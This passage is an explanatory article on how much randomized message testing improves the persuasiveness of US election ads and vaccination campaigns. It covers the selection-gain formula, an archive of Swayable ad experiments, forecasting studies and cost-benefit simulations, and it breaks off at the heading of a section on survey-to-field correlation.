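# How much message testing and optimization improve political and advertising persuasion

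## What message testing is and what decides how much it gains

Message testing means trying several versions of a message on random samples of people to decide which version to use. Election campaigns test video ads before they buy airtime, and websites test headlines. Public health agencies can use it too, since they rarely know beforehand which appeal will get people vaccinated. Commercial advertisers do something related called copy testing. In the process Pechmann and Andrews (2010) describe, focus groups react to a draft or storyboard, a copy test checks the final or nearly final ad, and surveys and sales data track the ad after it appears. Message testing in the strict sense is narrower than this process, because it covers only randomized comparisons made to choose among versions.

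How much message testing improves persuasion matters to anyone who worries about arguments being chosen for their power to convince rather than for their truth. Testing supports that worry only if the best of many versions is far more persuasive than an ordinary one. In that case, anyone who can write and test thousands of versions, by hand or with AI, can strongly influence other people's judgment.

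### A test from start to finish

Suppose a Senate campaign has made five video ads and can afford to air one. It recruits people online in its state and randomly assigns each of them to one of six groups. Five groups each watch a different ad, and the sixth watches a placebo, a video unrelated to the election. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes real tests of this kind, in which the placebo was a public service announcement about a topic such as smoking or texting while driving. After watching, everyone in the campaign's test rates how likely they are to vote for the candidate, and the analyst puts the answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

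Because people were assigned to videos at random, the groups differ only in the video they saw, apart from chance differences. The gap between an ad's group and the placebo group estimates the ad's persuasive effect, which is the average difference in an outcome between people randomly assigned to see a message and people randomly assigned not to see it. If the placebo group averages 50 and the five ad groups average 51.1, 53.7, 52.4, 50.3 and 52.5, the second ad has the largest estimated effect, 3.7 points, and the campaign airs it.

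A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages, so a move from 50% to 52% is two points. Other studies measure sales, clicks, or attitudes on seven-point scales, and effects on these different scales can't be compared directly. To make them comparable, researchers divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely values vary. For a yes-or-no choice on which people split evenly, the SD is 50 points, so a two-point effect is 0.04 SDs. Academics usually consider even 0.2 SDs a small effect.

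The campaign's test is a survey experiment, in which recruited people see the message in a questionnaire and respond immediately. In a field experiment, people see the message in ordinary life, such as in an ad break or a text from their pharmacy, and researchers measure the outcome there or later. Effects in the field tend to be much smaller because people look away and forget. Field experiments are a better guide to what an ad does, but on television they cost so much that campaigns seldom run them. Hewitt and colleagues note that a 2018 review of campaign field experiments included only one published experiment on candidate television ads, and it was too small to compare ads. So campaigns use surveys to choose their ads and hope the ads would rank the same way in the field.

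### How persuasive, and how much more persuasive

People discussing results like these can confuse a message's persuasive effect with the selection gain. The persuasive effect is measured against a placebo. The selection gain, usually given as a percentage, is how much more the selected message persuades than an average candidate would have, and it is what the campaign gets for the money it spends on testing.

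The strength of a set of ads does not determine how much testing them gains. Five ads that each move people by exactly four points are strong, but a test among them gains nothing. Five ads with effects between zero and 0.2 points could give a selection gain of nearly 100%, and the winner would still be weak. In *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, Tappin and Hewitt (2024) warn that a large relative increase in the impact of the vaccination campaigns they analyze need not be a large absolute one. A campaign can find its best ad without a placebo group, but it needs one to learn whether that ad has any effect.

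Comparing the winning ad with an average one makes sense because if a campaign does not test and its staff cannot tell good ads from bad ones, they will on average pick an average ad. Staff who can predict which ads work would do better than that, and testing would then add less.

### The formula

Selection gain depends on four things, and for effects that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) they combine into a simple product.

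In the ideal case, the campaign knows every ad's true effect. These effects have a mean μ and an SD τ. If the campaign picks the best of k ads, the winner will on average be E(k) SDs above the mean, where E(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1. E(k) has no convenient exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page on Gwern.net, tabulates it as 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The growth slows quickly, since going from two ads to ten adds about one SD, and going from ten to a hundred adds only about one more.

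Krieger, Lodish and Hu (2016), in *An Integrated Procedure to Pretest and Select Advertising Campaigns for TV*, did this step in reverse. They asked marketing executives how much profit a company would gain by testing two television campaigns instead of making just one, then divided the answer by 0.564 to calculate how much campaigns must differ. They concluded that advertisers test too few campaigns, but only nine executives answered, so the conclusion depends heavily on their informed guesses.

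Next comes noise. The campaign never sees true effects, only estimates, and each estimate is off by a random amount with an SD of s, the sampling error. (Noise in the placebo group does not count towards s for this purpose. It shifts all five estimates by the same amount and cannot change their order.) The estimates therefore vary more than the true effects do, with an SD of √(τ² + s²), and the ad that comes top is likely to be one that was both good and lucky. The correlation between estimated and true effects is the test reliability:

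r = τ / √(τ² + s²)

On average, the winner's true effect in the survey is r × E(k) × τ above the mean, which is less than its estimate suggests. Smith and Winkler (2006) call the general problem the "optimizer's curse". Anyone who ranks options by uncertain estimates and picks the top one should expect it to do worse than estimated.

The third step is from the survey to actual use. Let ρ be the correlation between the ads' true effects in the survey and in the field (the survey–field correlation). An ad whose true effect is one SD above average in the survey will, on average, be ρ SDs above average in the field. If ρ = 0, choosing by survey is no better than choosing at random. Tappin and Hewitt calculate that if ρ = 0.5, the truly better of two messages in the survey is also better in the field about 66% of the time.

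With more candidates, such exact agreement becomes rare. In the simulations on the Gwern.net page, the correlation between two measures has to reach about 0.66 before the best of five candidates on one measure has an even chance of being the best on the other. For the best of a hundred, it has to reach about 0.91. But a campaign only needs an ad that is reliably better than average in the field, not the single best one, and any positive ρ delivers that in expectation. A survey winner that comes second or third in the field therefore does not necessarily mean the survey failed.

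Last, divide by the average effect to turn the advantage into a percentage. This brings in the relative spread, τ/μ:

relative selection gain = (τ/μ) × ρ × r × E(k)

Tappin and Hewitt estimate the same quantity by simulation. They draw messages with correlated survey and field effects, add noise, pick the message with the highest estimate and record its true field effect. They repeat this 3,000 times for each set of values.

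The formula assumes that relative spread is the same in the survey and in the field. If the average effect in the field is a tenth of what it was in the survey, the differences between ads must also shrink to a tenth. Both research teams make this assumption, and Hewitt and colleagues say that to the best of their knowledge nobody has tested it. It could easily be wrong. Some ads may work well at first and then fade, while duller ones last, and a survey that measures effects immediately would miss the difference. The formula understates the gain if relative spread is larger in the field than in the survey, and overstates it if relative spread is smaller. The formula also assumes that effects follow a bell curve. If a few messages are far better than the rest, a large search can find much more than E(k) implies. This possibility matters most for tests of web pages and headlines.

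### A worked example

For example, the relative spread is about 0.5 for US election ads, and Tappin and Hewitt's best guess for the survey–field correlation, based on thin evidence, is also 0.5. If the test reliability is 0.7 and there are five ads, which gives a factor of 1.16, the gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 1.16, or about 20%.

The Senate campaign's numbers fit this case if its ads' true effects average two points with a spread of one. Its winning ad scored 3.7 points, 85% better than average. Much of that lead is luck, and an ad selected this way has an expected true effect in the survey of about 2.8 points, or 40% better than average. Half of that remaining advantage disappears between the survey and the field, so if an average ad moves people by 0.2 points in actual use, the campaign should expect 0.24 from this one. A consultant who reports the 85% is describing the survey data accurately,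 but the campaign should expect less than a quarter of that advantage in the field.

Even a reliability of 0.7 requires about 2,400 people per group, or 14,400 in all, if the outcome SD is 50 points. Adjusting for things like party and age, which the campaign can ask about before showing the video, somewhat reduces the number needed.

Halving ρ halves the gain to 10%. Halving r does the same, but r falls slowly as the sample shrinks. If a campaign recruits half as many people, r falls from 0.7 to 0.57 and the gain from 20% to 17%. The campaign would have to cut the sample to about a seventh to halve r. Testing two ads instead of five roughly halves E(k), which also reduces the gain to about 10%. Halving the relative spread would give 10% too if r stayed the same, but r falls when τ does. If the ads differ by half as much and the sample stays the same, r drops to 0.44 and the gain to about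 6%, the largest reduction of the four. Testing is therefore least useful when the ads are similar, because the best ad is only slightly better than the others and noise makes it harder to identify.

The gain from testing many more ads, which matters for machine-written messages, depends on whether the number of respondents grows with the number of ads. The table keeps relative spread and ρ at 0.5. In the third column, every ad gets 2,400 viewers however many ads there are. In the fourth, the campaign divides the same 14,400 people among all the ads and the placebo.

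| Ads tested | E(k) | Gain with 2,400 people per ad | Gain with 14,400 people in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 10% | 11% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 27% | 23% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 33% | 22% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 44% | 15% |

Testing twenty times as many ads, each with a full-sized group, slightly more than doubles the gain. With a fixed pool of respondents, the campaign gains most by testing roughly ten or twenty ads. Testing a hundred gains less than testing five, because with only about 140 people per ad, the winning ad is chosen mostly by luck. Advertising researchers have long studied this trade-off. An early paper in *Management Science*, *Determining Sample Size for Pretesting Comparative Effectiveness of Advertising Copies*, weighs the cost of recruiting more people against the cost of missing the best ad.

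### Reach

A message's total impact is its effect per person times its reach, the number of people who receive it and attend to it. At 0.2 points per person, an average ad that reaches a million people wins over about 2,000 of them, and the selected ad wins over about 2,400. If the ads reach ten thousand people, the numbers are 20 and 24. Selecting a better ad doesn't increase reach, so the same 20% gain means 400 more people in the first case and 4 more in the second. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that ad testing makes money matter more in elections, because the campaigns that can already buy the most airtime gain the most from it.

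Testing also uses money that could have paid to reach more people. Tappin and Hewitt give the example of a vaccination campaign with a budget of $105,000, the average in a set of real social media campaigns. A small test with two videos at $1,000 each and 900 respondents at 75 cents each costs $2,675. If it finds a message that is 10% better, the campaign's total impact rises by only 8%, because slightly fewer people see the message. A campaign that spends a fifth of its budget on testing needs a message about 25% better to break even.

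At those prices, the Senate campaign's test of five ads with 14,400 respondents would cost $15,800. After paying for the test, a campaign with a budget of $105,000 would have about 3% more impact overall from its 20% better ad, and a campaign with a million dollars would have about 19% more. The 44% gain from testing a hundred ads needs some 242,000 respondents and costs around $280,000, including $100,000 to make the ads. If software made the ads for free, the campaign would still have to pay about $180,000 for respondents.

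## 146 ad experiments by US election campaigns

The relative spread of about 0.5 in the worked example comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who analyzed every candidate video ad that US campaigns tested with one company in 2018 and 2020. They argue that neither scholars nor campaigns could have estimated this number with reasonable precision without the archive of these tests.

### The archive

Swayable sells online survey experiments to campaigns and brands. A campaign uploads several videos and chooses which states the respondents should come from. Swayable then recruits the respondents and runs the test. Results often come back within 24 hours, according to *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising* (Lempinen, 2024).

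The 146 experiments tested 617 video ads by 51 campaigns on about half a million respondents. Every ad supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican. Hewitt and colleagues left out ads about issues, ads meant only to raise turnout, and static images. Such testing is now routine in close races, at least on the Democratic side. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 toss-up House races in 2018 and 20 of the 36 in 2022, and in every toss-up Senate race in 2020 and 2022.

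The archive's main strength is that it is complete. Campaigns normally keep their experiments private, and those they release are a biased sample. A campaign may hide a failure because it is embarrassing or a success so that opponents can't copy it, and researchers often don't publish null results. Here the contracts let Swayable share all its data, and the researchers had permission to publish whatever they found.

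A different set of experiments shows how badly selective publication can mislead. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments on ads from the 2016 presidential race. On average, the ads moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen four. Three ads backfired, one of them by almost half a point, and the fourth worked by more than 0.4 points. (The paper printed 0.5 for the successful ad, which *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects.) Readers would have concluded that ads are powerful and erratic, when most of the variation was due to chance.

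In most of the surveys, Swayable kept no record of people who saw a video and then quit, so the researchers can't fully check whether some ads drove certain viewers away. Swayable's engineers could reconstruct the missing records for 22 of the 2020 experiments. About 4% of people in these experiments quit after seeing their video, and the choice of video significantly affected how many finished in only one experiment. The 2018 data are weaker because respondents could answer "no opinion". Those who had watched the placebo did so more often, probably because they had never heard of the candidate. Leaving these people out could distort the average effect for 2018, but it shifts the estimates for all the ads in an experiment by about the same amount, so it should have little influence on how much they differ.

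### How much the ads differ

Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many experiments, can separate real differences between ads from sampling noise because analysts can calculate how much noise to expect. The expected noise depends on how many people watched an ad and how much their answers vary.

Suppose the estimates for a few hundred ads have an SD of 0.66 points, and chance alone would produce an SD of 0.56. Variances (squared SDs) from independent sources add, so the variance of the true effects is 0.66² − 0.56², or about 0.12. Its square root, roughly 0.35 points, is the spread τ. This method measures how much the ads differ but can't identify the good ones. It is reliable only with many ads, because it subtracts one uncertain number from another that is only slightly larger.

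The full analysis also accounts for noise in the shared placebo group. To check the method, Hewitt and colleagues ran it on simulated ads with identical true effects. It wrongly detected differences about 5% of the time, the intended error rate.

These are the results for vote choice, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. "Downballot" means races below the presidency, such as those for the Senate and House. The 2018 ads were also all for downballot races.

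| Election | People per ad | Average effect (μ) | Spread (τ) | τ/μ | Spread within an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 479 | 2.27 (1.60–2.94) | 1.42 (0.90–1.99) | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 2020 downballot | 348 | 1.18 (0.86–1.51) | 0.47 (0.00–0.85) | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 2020 presidential | 717 | 0.85 (0.69–1.00) | 0.34 (0.14–0.50) | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The ads differ very little in absolute terms, with a spread of only 0.03 SDs even in 2018. But the average effects are small too, so an ad one spread above the average is about 50% more persuasive than the average ad. Hewitt and colleagues report an average ratio of the spread to the average effect of 0.51. That figure seems to combine vote choice with favorability (how much people like the candidate), on which the ads had somewhat larger effects. For vote choice alone, the three ratios average 0.47.

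The ratio that matters to a campaign is probably a bit lower still. Some of the overall spread arises because voters are easier to move in some races than in others, and a campaign can't exploit that by choosing among its own ads. Within single experiments, the ratios for vote choice average about 0.42. For the 2020 downballot races, the interval for the spread extends to zero, so testing may have gained those campaigns nothing on vote choice.

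Coppock and colleagues appear to disagree with all this, because they conclude that ads do not vary greatly in effectiveness. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people either some of that week's presidential ads or a car insurance ad as a placebo. They tested 49 ads on 34,000 people. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the estimated spread across ads was 2 points. They could not rule out that all the ads were equally effective (P = 0.07).

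However, a spread of 2 points is nearly six times what the Swayable archive gives for presidential ads, and nearly three times the average effect in the same experiments. Both of Coppock and colleagues' figures are imprecise. Many of the groups had only about 250 people, so each estimate was very noisy, and the results are compatible with no spread at all or with a large one. If the figures were exact, a campaign would gain far more by testing than the Swayable data suggest. The two papers differ mainly in what they compare the spread with. Coppock and colleagues call it small because even the best ads change few votes, which is also true of the ads in the Swayable archive. A campaign deciding whether to test cares about the spread relative to the average, and the Swayable data are much more informative about that.

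### A winner that looks better than it is

To estimate what a typical test could deliver, suppose a campaign tests five ads on 717 people each, the average group size in the archive. Suppose also that the ads' true effects average 0.85 points with a spread of 0.34, as in the 2020 presidential figures.

The calculation also needs the SD of people's answers after adjusting for what the campaign already knows about them. Party, ideology and opinion of Donald Trump predict most of a presidential vote, so this residual SD should be far below the 50 points of a raw yes-or-no vote. Assume it is 15 points. Then:

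- The sampling error of each ad's estimate is 15/√717, or about 0.56 points, which is larger than the spread of the true effects.
- The estimates have an SD of √(0.34² + 0.56²), or about 0.66 points.
- The highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 SDs above the mean, so the winner appears to move people by 0.85 + 1.16 × 0.66, or about 1.6 points.
- The test reliability is 0.34/0.66, or about 0.52, so the winner's true effect averages 0.85 + 0.52 × 1.16 × 0.34, or about 1.06 points.

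The winning ad appears 90% better than average but is actually 24% better. An analyst who knows the spread of ad effects can correct for this by multiplying the apparent lead by the square of the reliability, here about 0.27. The correction doesn't change which ad wins, but it keeps the campaign from overestimating the ad's advantage. If the correlation between survey and field effects is 0.5, the advantage in actual use falls to about 12%.

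If the residual SD were 30 points instead of 15, the winning ad would appear to move people by 2.2 points but would actually move them by 0.97, only 13% more than an average ad. The gain from testing would be about half as large as with an SD of 15, even though the winner's apparent effect would be larger.

The gain from testing also depends heavily on the election. With the 2018 averages, five ads and 479 people per ad, the winner would be about 52% better than average in the survey even with a residual SD of 30 points, because the 2018 ads differed so much more. A campaign for a little-known House candidate may therefore have much more to gain from a test than a presidential campaign, though it usually has less money to spend on one.

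### Choosing without a test

Testing adds less if theory or experience can already identify the good ads. Hewitt and colleagues first examined whether theory could. They collected ideas about what makes ads work from academic research and from Swayable's clients. Research assistants then rated whether each ad had a positive or negative tone, used a politician, a woman or an ordinary person to deliver the message, stirred anger or enthusiasm, gave facts about policy, or looked expensive. Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether ads with each feature persuaded more in each set of elections.

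Only one of 39 comparisons across elections gave a statistically significant result in the same direction every time. In that comparison, "pushy" ads, which bluntly tell viewers what to think or do, improved favorability more than other ads in both sets of 2020 races. They had no consistent advantage on vote choice, and the assistants often disagreed about which ads were pushy. Other features mattered in some elections but not others. Lempinen reports that ads focusing on issues did well in the 2018 congressional races but not in 2020, and that female messengers helped in the presidential race but not further down the ballot.

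Requiring a feature to be significant in all three sets of elections is a strict standard. A feature with a real but modest effect that researchers would detect half the time in any one set will pass in all three only one time in eight. Within a single election, the main features together explained up to about a third of the differences between ads in some of the analyses. Hewitt and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful share, which seems a little harsh. The bigger problem for a campaign is that it learns which features matter only after the experiments, and the features that matter may have changed by the next election.

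Research outside elections has found similar results. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face, such as whether to tell a story, use humor, or stress gains rather than losses. The review drew on 1,149 studies with about 280,000 participants. The better option was typically more persuasive by about 0.20 standard deviations (a correlation of 0.10).

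They also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the effect would probably fall if someone used the same technique again. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative values, so the option that is better on average could easily be worse next time. Negative political ads, for example, were almost exactly as persuasive as positive ones on average, but the interval ran from a correlation of −0.42 to 0.41. Taking account of the audience or the type of message hardly helped. Even in the most favorable cases, specifying two such conditions typically raised the correlation by only 0.07.

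The two dependable techniques were giving more evidence and disrupt-then-reframe, a sales trick in which the seller says something confusing and then immediately restates the offer in an attractive way. The evidence for disrupt-then-reframe comes from only 14 studies with about 1,100 people.

A typical difference of 0.20 SDs is several times larger than the 0.03 SDs by which even the 2018 election ads differed. Publication bias probably explains part of the gap, since the median study had only 161 participants and small studies need large effects to reach significance. O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that their averages may be inflated. Attitudes to an unfamiliar product or health habit are also probably easier to change than votes.

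The remaining option is to rely on experience. Consultants traditionally show an ad to a focus group of 10 or 15 people, adjust it according to their reactions, and otherwise rely on instinct, according to Lempinen. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues measured how good those instincts are. They first measured the effects of 172 written messages on 21 issues, including marijuana legalization, student debt and border security, in a survey experiment with 23,167 people, most of whom answered about several issues. The messages came from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

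They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages had worked. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople expected much larger effects than the messages had, but after the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than laypeople's. Neither experience nor expertise in the issue helped.

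Some of this failure may be due to noise in the measured effects. The experiment produced about 67,000 answers, fewer than 400 per message even counting the control group, so even a perfect forecaster would have seemed to make mistakes. But noise affects both groups equally, so it can't easily explain why professionals had no clear advantage. A better objection is that the messages were short texts about issues, and consultants may be better at judging video ads for a candidate they know well, or at spotting an obviously terrible ad. Still, the result supports assuming that a campaign that doesn't test would run an average ad. It also suggests that a campaign can't save money by having its experts discard most of the ads before the test.

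### What testing is worth to a campaign

Hewitt and colleagues simulated the trade-off between testing and buying airtime for Senate campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million. They assumed that each ad costs $15,000 to make, that each survey respondent costs $2.50, and that ordinary television advertising wins one net vote per $200, a figure from earlier research on real elections.

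For each budget, they simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of number of ads and number of respondents. In each simulation, the campaign picked the ad with the highest estimate and spent the rest of its money airing it. They then looked for the combination that won the most votes. With a relative spread of 0.51, the best plan was to spend about 10–13% of the budget on testing. The best share was zero with a relative spread of 0.01, and about 13–17% with a relative spread of 1.01.

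At $200 per vote, a campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing, and one with $5 million would win 25,000. Testing would add 1,581 votes for the smaller campaign and 15,197 for the larger one, gains of 32% and 61% after paying for the tests. The cost per vote would fall to about $152 for the smaller campaign and $124 for the larger one.

The richer campaign gains more in percentage terms because it can afford to test more ads on more people. If both campaigns spend 12% of their budgets on testing, the smaller one can test four ads on 24,000 respondents for $120,000, while the larger one can test twenty ads on 120,000 respondents for $600,000. In a Senate race with three million voters, the larger campaign's 15,197 extra votes would be about half a percentage point, which would change the result only if the race were very close.

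These percentages depend on the optimistic assumption, built into the simulation, that an ad 50% better than average in the survey is also 50% better on television. This amounts to a survey–field correlation of 1. If the correlation were 0.5, the chosen ad would keep only half its advantage, but the test would cost just as much.

| Media budget | Votes without testing | Extra votes from testing | Gain in the simulation | Gain if ρ = 0.5 |
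|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 32% | about 10% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 61% | about 24% |

The last column assumes that both campaigns still spend 12% of their budgets on testing. Campaigns that knew the correlation was so low would spend less on testing and do slightly better.

Lempinen quotes David Broockman, one of the paper's lead authors, as saying that ads developed with these methods can "easily double the effectiveness of their advertising spending". The paper's simulation does not support doubling as the usual gain. To double its votes after spending 12% of its budget on testing, a campaign would need an ad about 127% better than average. With a relative spread of 0.51, that is 2.5 spreads above the mean, which is what a campaign could expect from the best of a hundred ads if its test had no noise and the results carried over perfectly to television.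 Making a hundred ads would cost $1.5 million, far more than 12% of even the largest budget in the simulation.

The remark makes more sense for a campaign that would otherwise have chosen a poor ad. An ad one standard deviation above the average is about three times as effective as an ad one standard deviation below it, so a campaign that uses testing to replace a poor ad with a good one can easily double the effect. But nobody knows beforehand which campaigns would choose badly, and the average gain already includes them.

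### How far to trust the numbers

Four of the paper's eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, and two of them co-founded it. Hewitt worked there for part of 2020, and he and Tappin founded an organization that does public opinion research. If the ads had barely differed in their effects, Swayable's product would have been almost worthless, so the company had a clear stake in the result. As safeguards, the academic authors did the analysis, registered their plans in advance, had someone else verify the analysis, and made replication data public. These safeguards don't rule out problems in how Swayable originally collected the data, but the incentives alone are not a good reason to dismiss the result.

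The research on election ads also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Broockman co-wrote the Swayable paper, led the forecasting study and edited O'Keefe and Hoeken's review for the journal. Coppock co-wrote both papers on the spread of ad effects.

The data cover only video ads from the Democratic side in two US election years, and only ads that campaigns thought worth producing. Republican ads might vary more or less than these, and ads from a process that deliberately generates strange ideas might too. Consultants presumably drop most strange ideas before filming.

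A test is also useful only if its results still hold when the ad airs. The evidence is limited but encouraging. Coppock and colleagues tested seven of their ads in more than one week and found that each worked about equally well each time. Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed experiments that tested policy ads twice, six months apart, and found that the ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second time.

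The simulation may underestimate the benefit of testing because it treats a test only as a way to choose among finished ads. A campaign can also use the results to make better ads, as Packer recommends in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, on Swayable's website. He writes that repeated testing and revision lead to the highest levels of persuasion, and that the top 10% of ads can persuade people on any topic. He also writes that in 2025 Swayable tested ads for the great majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts.

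These are a vendor's claims, and Packer gives no effect sizes to support them. The claim about the top 10% is especially weak evidence because he mentions no correction for luck. With the sampling error of 0.56 points from the presidential example, the top tenth of a large set of ads would appear to move people by about 1.8 points even if every ad had a true effect of 0.85 points. Repeated revision could well produce better ads, but showing this would require retesting the final versions alongside the originals on new respondents.

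The greatest uncertainty is still how well survey results carry over to television. Hewitt and colleagues assume, but did not test, that the differences between ads shrink there in the same proportion as the average effect. Testing this directly would require measuring the effects of many different ads in the field. Each effect there is so small that every ad would need an enormous audience, and few campaigns would knowingly show most of that audience their weaker ads.

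## Vaccination messages: whether survey winners also win in the field

A health agency that wants more people vaccinated, like a Senate campaign, has to decide how to split its budget between testing messages and showing them. Tappin and Hewitt analyzed this decision for social media campaigns. The Senate simulation assumed that survey results carry over perfectly to the field. Tappin and Hewitt looked for evidence on how well they carry over and found very little.

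### What a test costs and what it returns

In their model, a campaign that doesn't test makes one video for $1,000 and spends the rest of its money showing it. With a budget of $105,000, and a cost of $3.41 for each person whose attitude or belief changes, it influences about 30,500 people. A campaign that tests pays $1,000 for every video and $0.75 for every respondent, and spends what is left on showing the winner. Compared with not testing, its impact is:

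impact ratio = (budget − cost of test) / (budget − $1,000) × (1 + selection gain)

The cost of influencing a person cancels out of this ratio, so it doesn't affect whether testing is worth the money. It does determine how many people a given percentage represents.

The selection gain depends on three poorly known numbers: the average effect in a survey, the relative spread, and the survey–field correlation. For the average effect, Tappin and Hewitt collected 37 estimates, nearly all from studies of COVID-19 messages, with a mean of 0.12 SDs and a median of 0.08. For the relative spread, they reanalyzed ten studies of health messages and found a mean of 0.59 and a median of 0.27. Half of these studies had seven messages or fewer, too few to measure a spread precisely, and most of the messages were lines of text. Three studies of political videos gave higher ratios, with a median of 0.95. Tappin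 and Hewitt chose 0.4 for the relative spread and 0.5 for the correlation.

The table shows their three sets of values and how much a $105,000 campaign gains or loses overall from testing. The 47% figure comes from putting their optimistic values into the selection-gain formula. The other results come from their simulations.

| | Pessimistic | Best guess | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect in the survey (μ) | 0.05 SDs | 0.10 SDs | 0.20 SDs |
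| Relative spread (τ/μ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Survey–field correlation (ρ) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Two messages, 900 respondents | −2% | +4% | +21% |
| Seven messages, 4,500 respondents | −8% | +8% | about +47% |

Testing seven messages with 4,500 respondents is the best plan for a campaign that trusts the best-guess values. It costs $10,375, about a tenth of the budget, and the campaign wastes most of that if the pessimistic values are true. The small test costs only $2,675, so it can't do much harm. If the three scenarios were equally likely, the larger test would still do better on average, at about +16% against +8%. But the optimistic scenario requires all three numbers to be favorable at once, and the small test is the better choice for an agency that mainly wants to avoid doing worse than it would have without a test.

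The selection-gain formula gives nearly the same results as the simulations. With 900 respondents split between two messages and a control group, each message gets 300 viewers. Tappin and Hewitt assume that things like age and gender explain 10% of the variance in answers, so the sampling error is √(0.9/300), or 0.055 SDs. The true effects have a spread of 0.04 SDs, which makes the test reliability 0.59. The selection gain is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.59 × 0.56, or 6.7%. The test leaves 1.6% less money for showing the video, so the net gain is about 5%, compared with 4% in the simulation. The average over 3,000 simulated tests has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. For the larger test, the formula gives a net gain of 8.4%.

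The formula also gives the minimum survey–field correlation at which a test pays for itself. With the other best guesses unchanged, this is about 0.12 for the small test and about 0.26 for the larger one.

These gains are much smaller than the 32% and 61% simulated for Senate campaigns. Most of the gap comes from the survey–field correlation. With a correlation of 1, as in the Senate simulation, the health campaign would gain 26% from the seven-message test. With a correlation of 0.5, the $1 million Senate campaign would gain only about 10%. The health campaign's lower relative spread, 0.4 instead of 0.51, also reduces its gain.

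Cheaper videos partly make up for the health campaign's smaller budget. A tenth of $105,000 would pay for ten videos at $1,000 each, while a tenth of $1 million would pay for only six television ads at $15,000 each. Health campaigns with larger budgets, of $210,000 or $420,000, gain 5–20% from testing under the best guesses, and they can also afford to hire help. If a $105,000 campaign has to pay a consultant $10,000 to run the test, the gain disappears, so Tappin and Hewitt suggest that agencies work with academics who would run it in return for the right to publish the results.

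### What a 4% gain means in people

Tappin and Hewitt estimate that a 4% gain means about 1,200 more people influenced and 700 more vaccinated. These counts are much less certain than the percentage. They rely on *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 819 randomized experiments from 376 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, surveyed samples of users who saw a campaign's ads and users who didn't. On average, the ads raised the share of favorable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. The campaigns reached 2.1 billion people, so about 11.6 million were influenced at a cost of $39.4 million, or $3.41 each.

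"Influenced" means only that a person gave a favorable answer, for example that the vaccine is safe. The ads had their largest effect, 1.23 points, on whether people said they knew where to get vaccinated. The estimated effect on willingness to get vaccinated was 0.10 points, with a standard error of 0.42, so the ads may have had no effect on it. Five campaigns in Mexico also affected awareness more than belief. According to *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico*, the best of them raised the share of people who remembered the ad by 11.6 points, but no campaign raised the perceived importance of vaccination by more than 3.2 points.

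Athey and colleagues had no data on who got vaccinated after seeing an ad, so they compared US counties and found that each additional favorable answer was associated with about 0.6 additional vaccinations. They divided the $3.41 cost per additional favorable answer by 0.6 to estimate a cost of $5.68 per vaccination. However, counties differ in politics and age, which affect both answers and vaccination, and an ad that changes someone's answer doesn't change their politics or age. Tappin and Hewitt cite other research that found 0.33 to 0.55 vaccinations per favorable answer, which would make the cost $6 to $10 per vaccination.

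Results differ among studies that looked at vaccination more directly. *Impact of behavioral insights-informed social media campaigns on HPV vaccination in Bangladesh* cites an estimate of about $6 per additional vaccinated girl. But *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* reports that UNICEF's persuasive Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines in Ukraine, India and Pakistan had no detectable effect on vaccination coverage. The posts ran in early 2022, when most people who wanted the vaccine had probably already had it.

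Meta's experiments are probably too small to replace surveys for choosing ads. Meta limits the number of responses, and the average experiment in the archive had only 1,861, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the campaigns' relative spread was 0.4, their true effects differed by only about 0.2 points, so an agency that picked the campaign with the best result would be choosing almost at random. Athey and colleagues found no evidence that effects differed between experiments, but with samples this small, that is little evidence that the effects were the same.

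### The evidence for a correlation of 0.5

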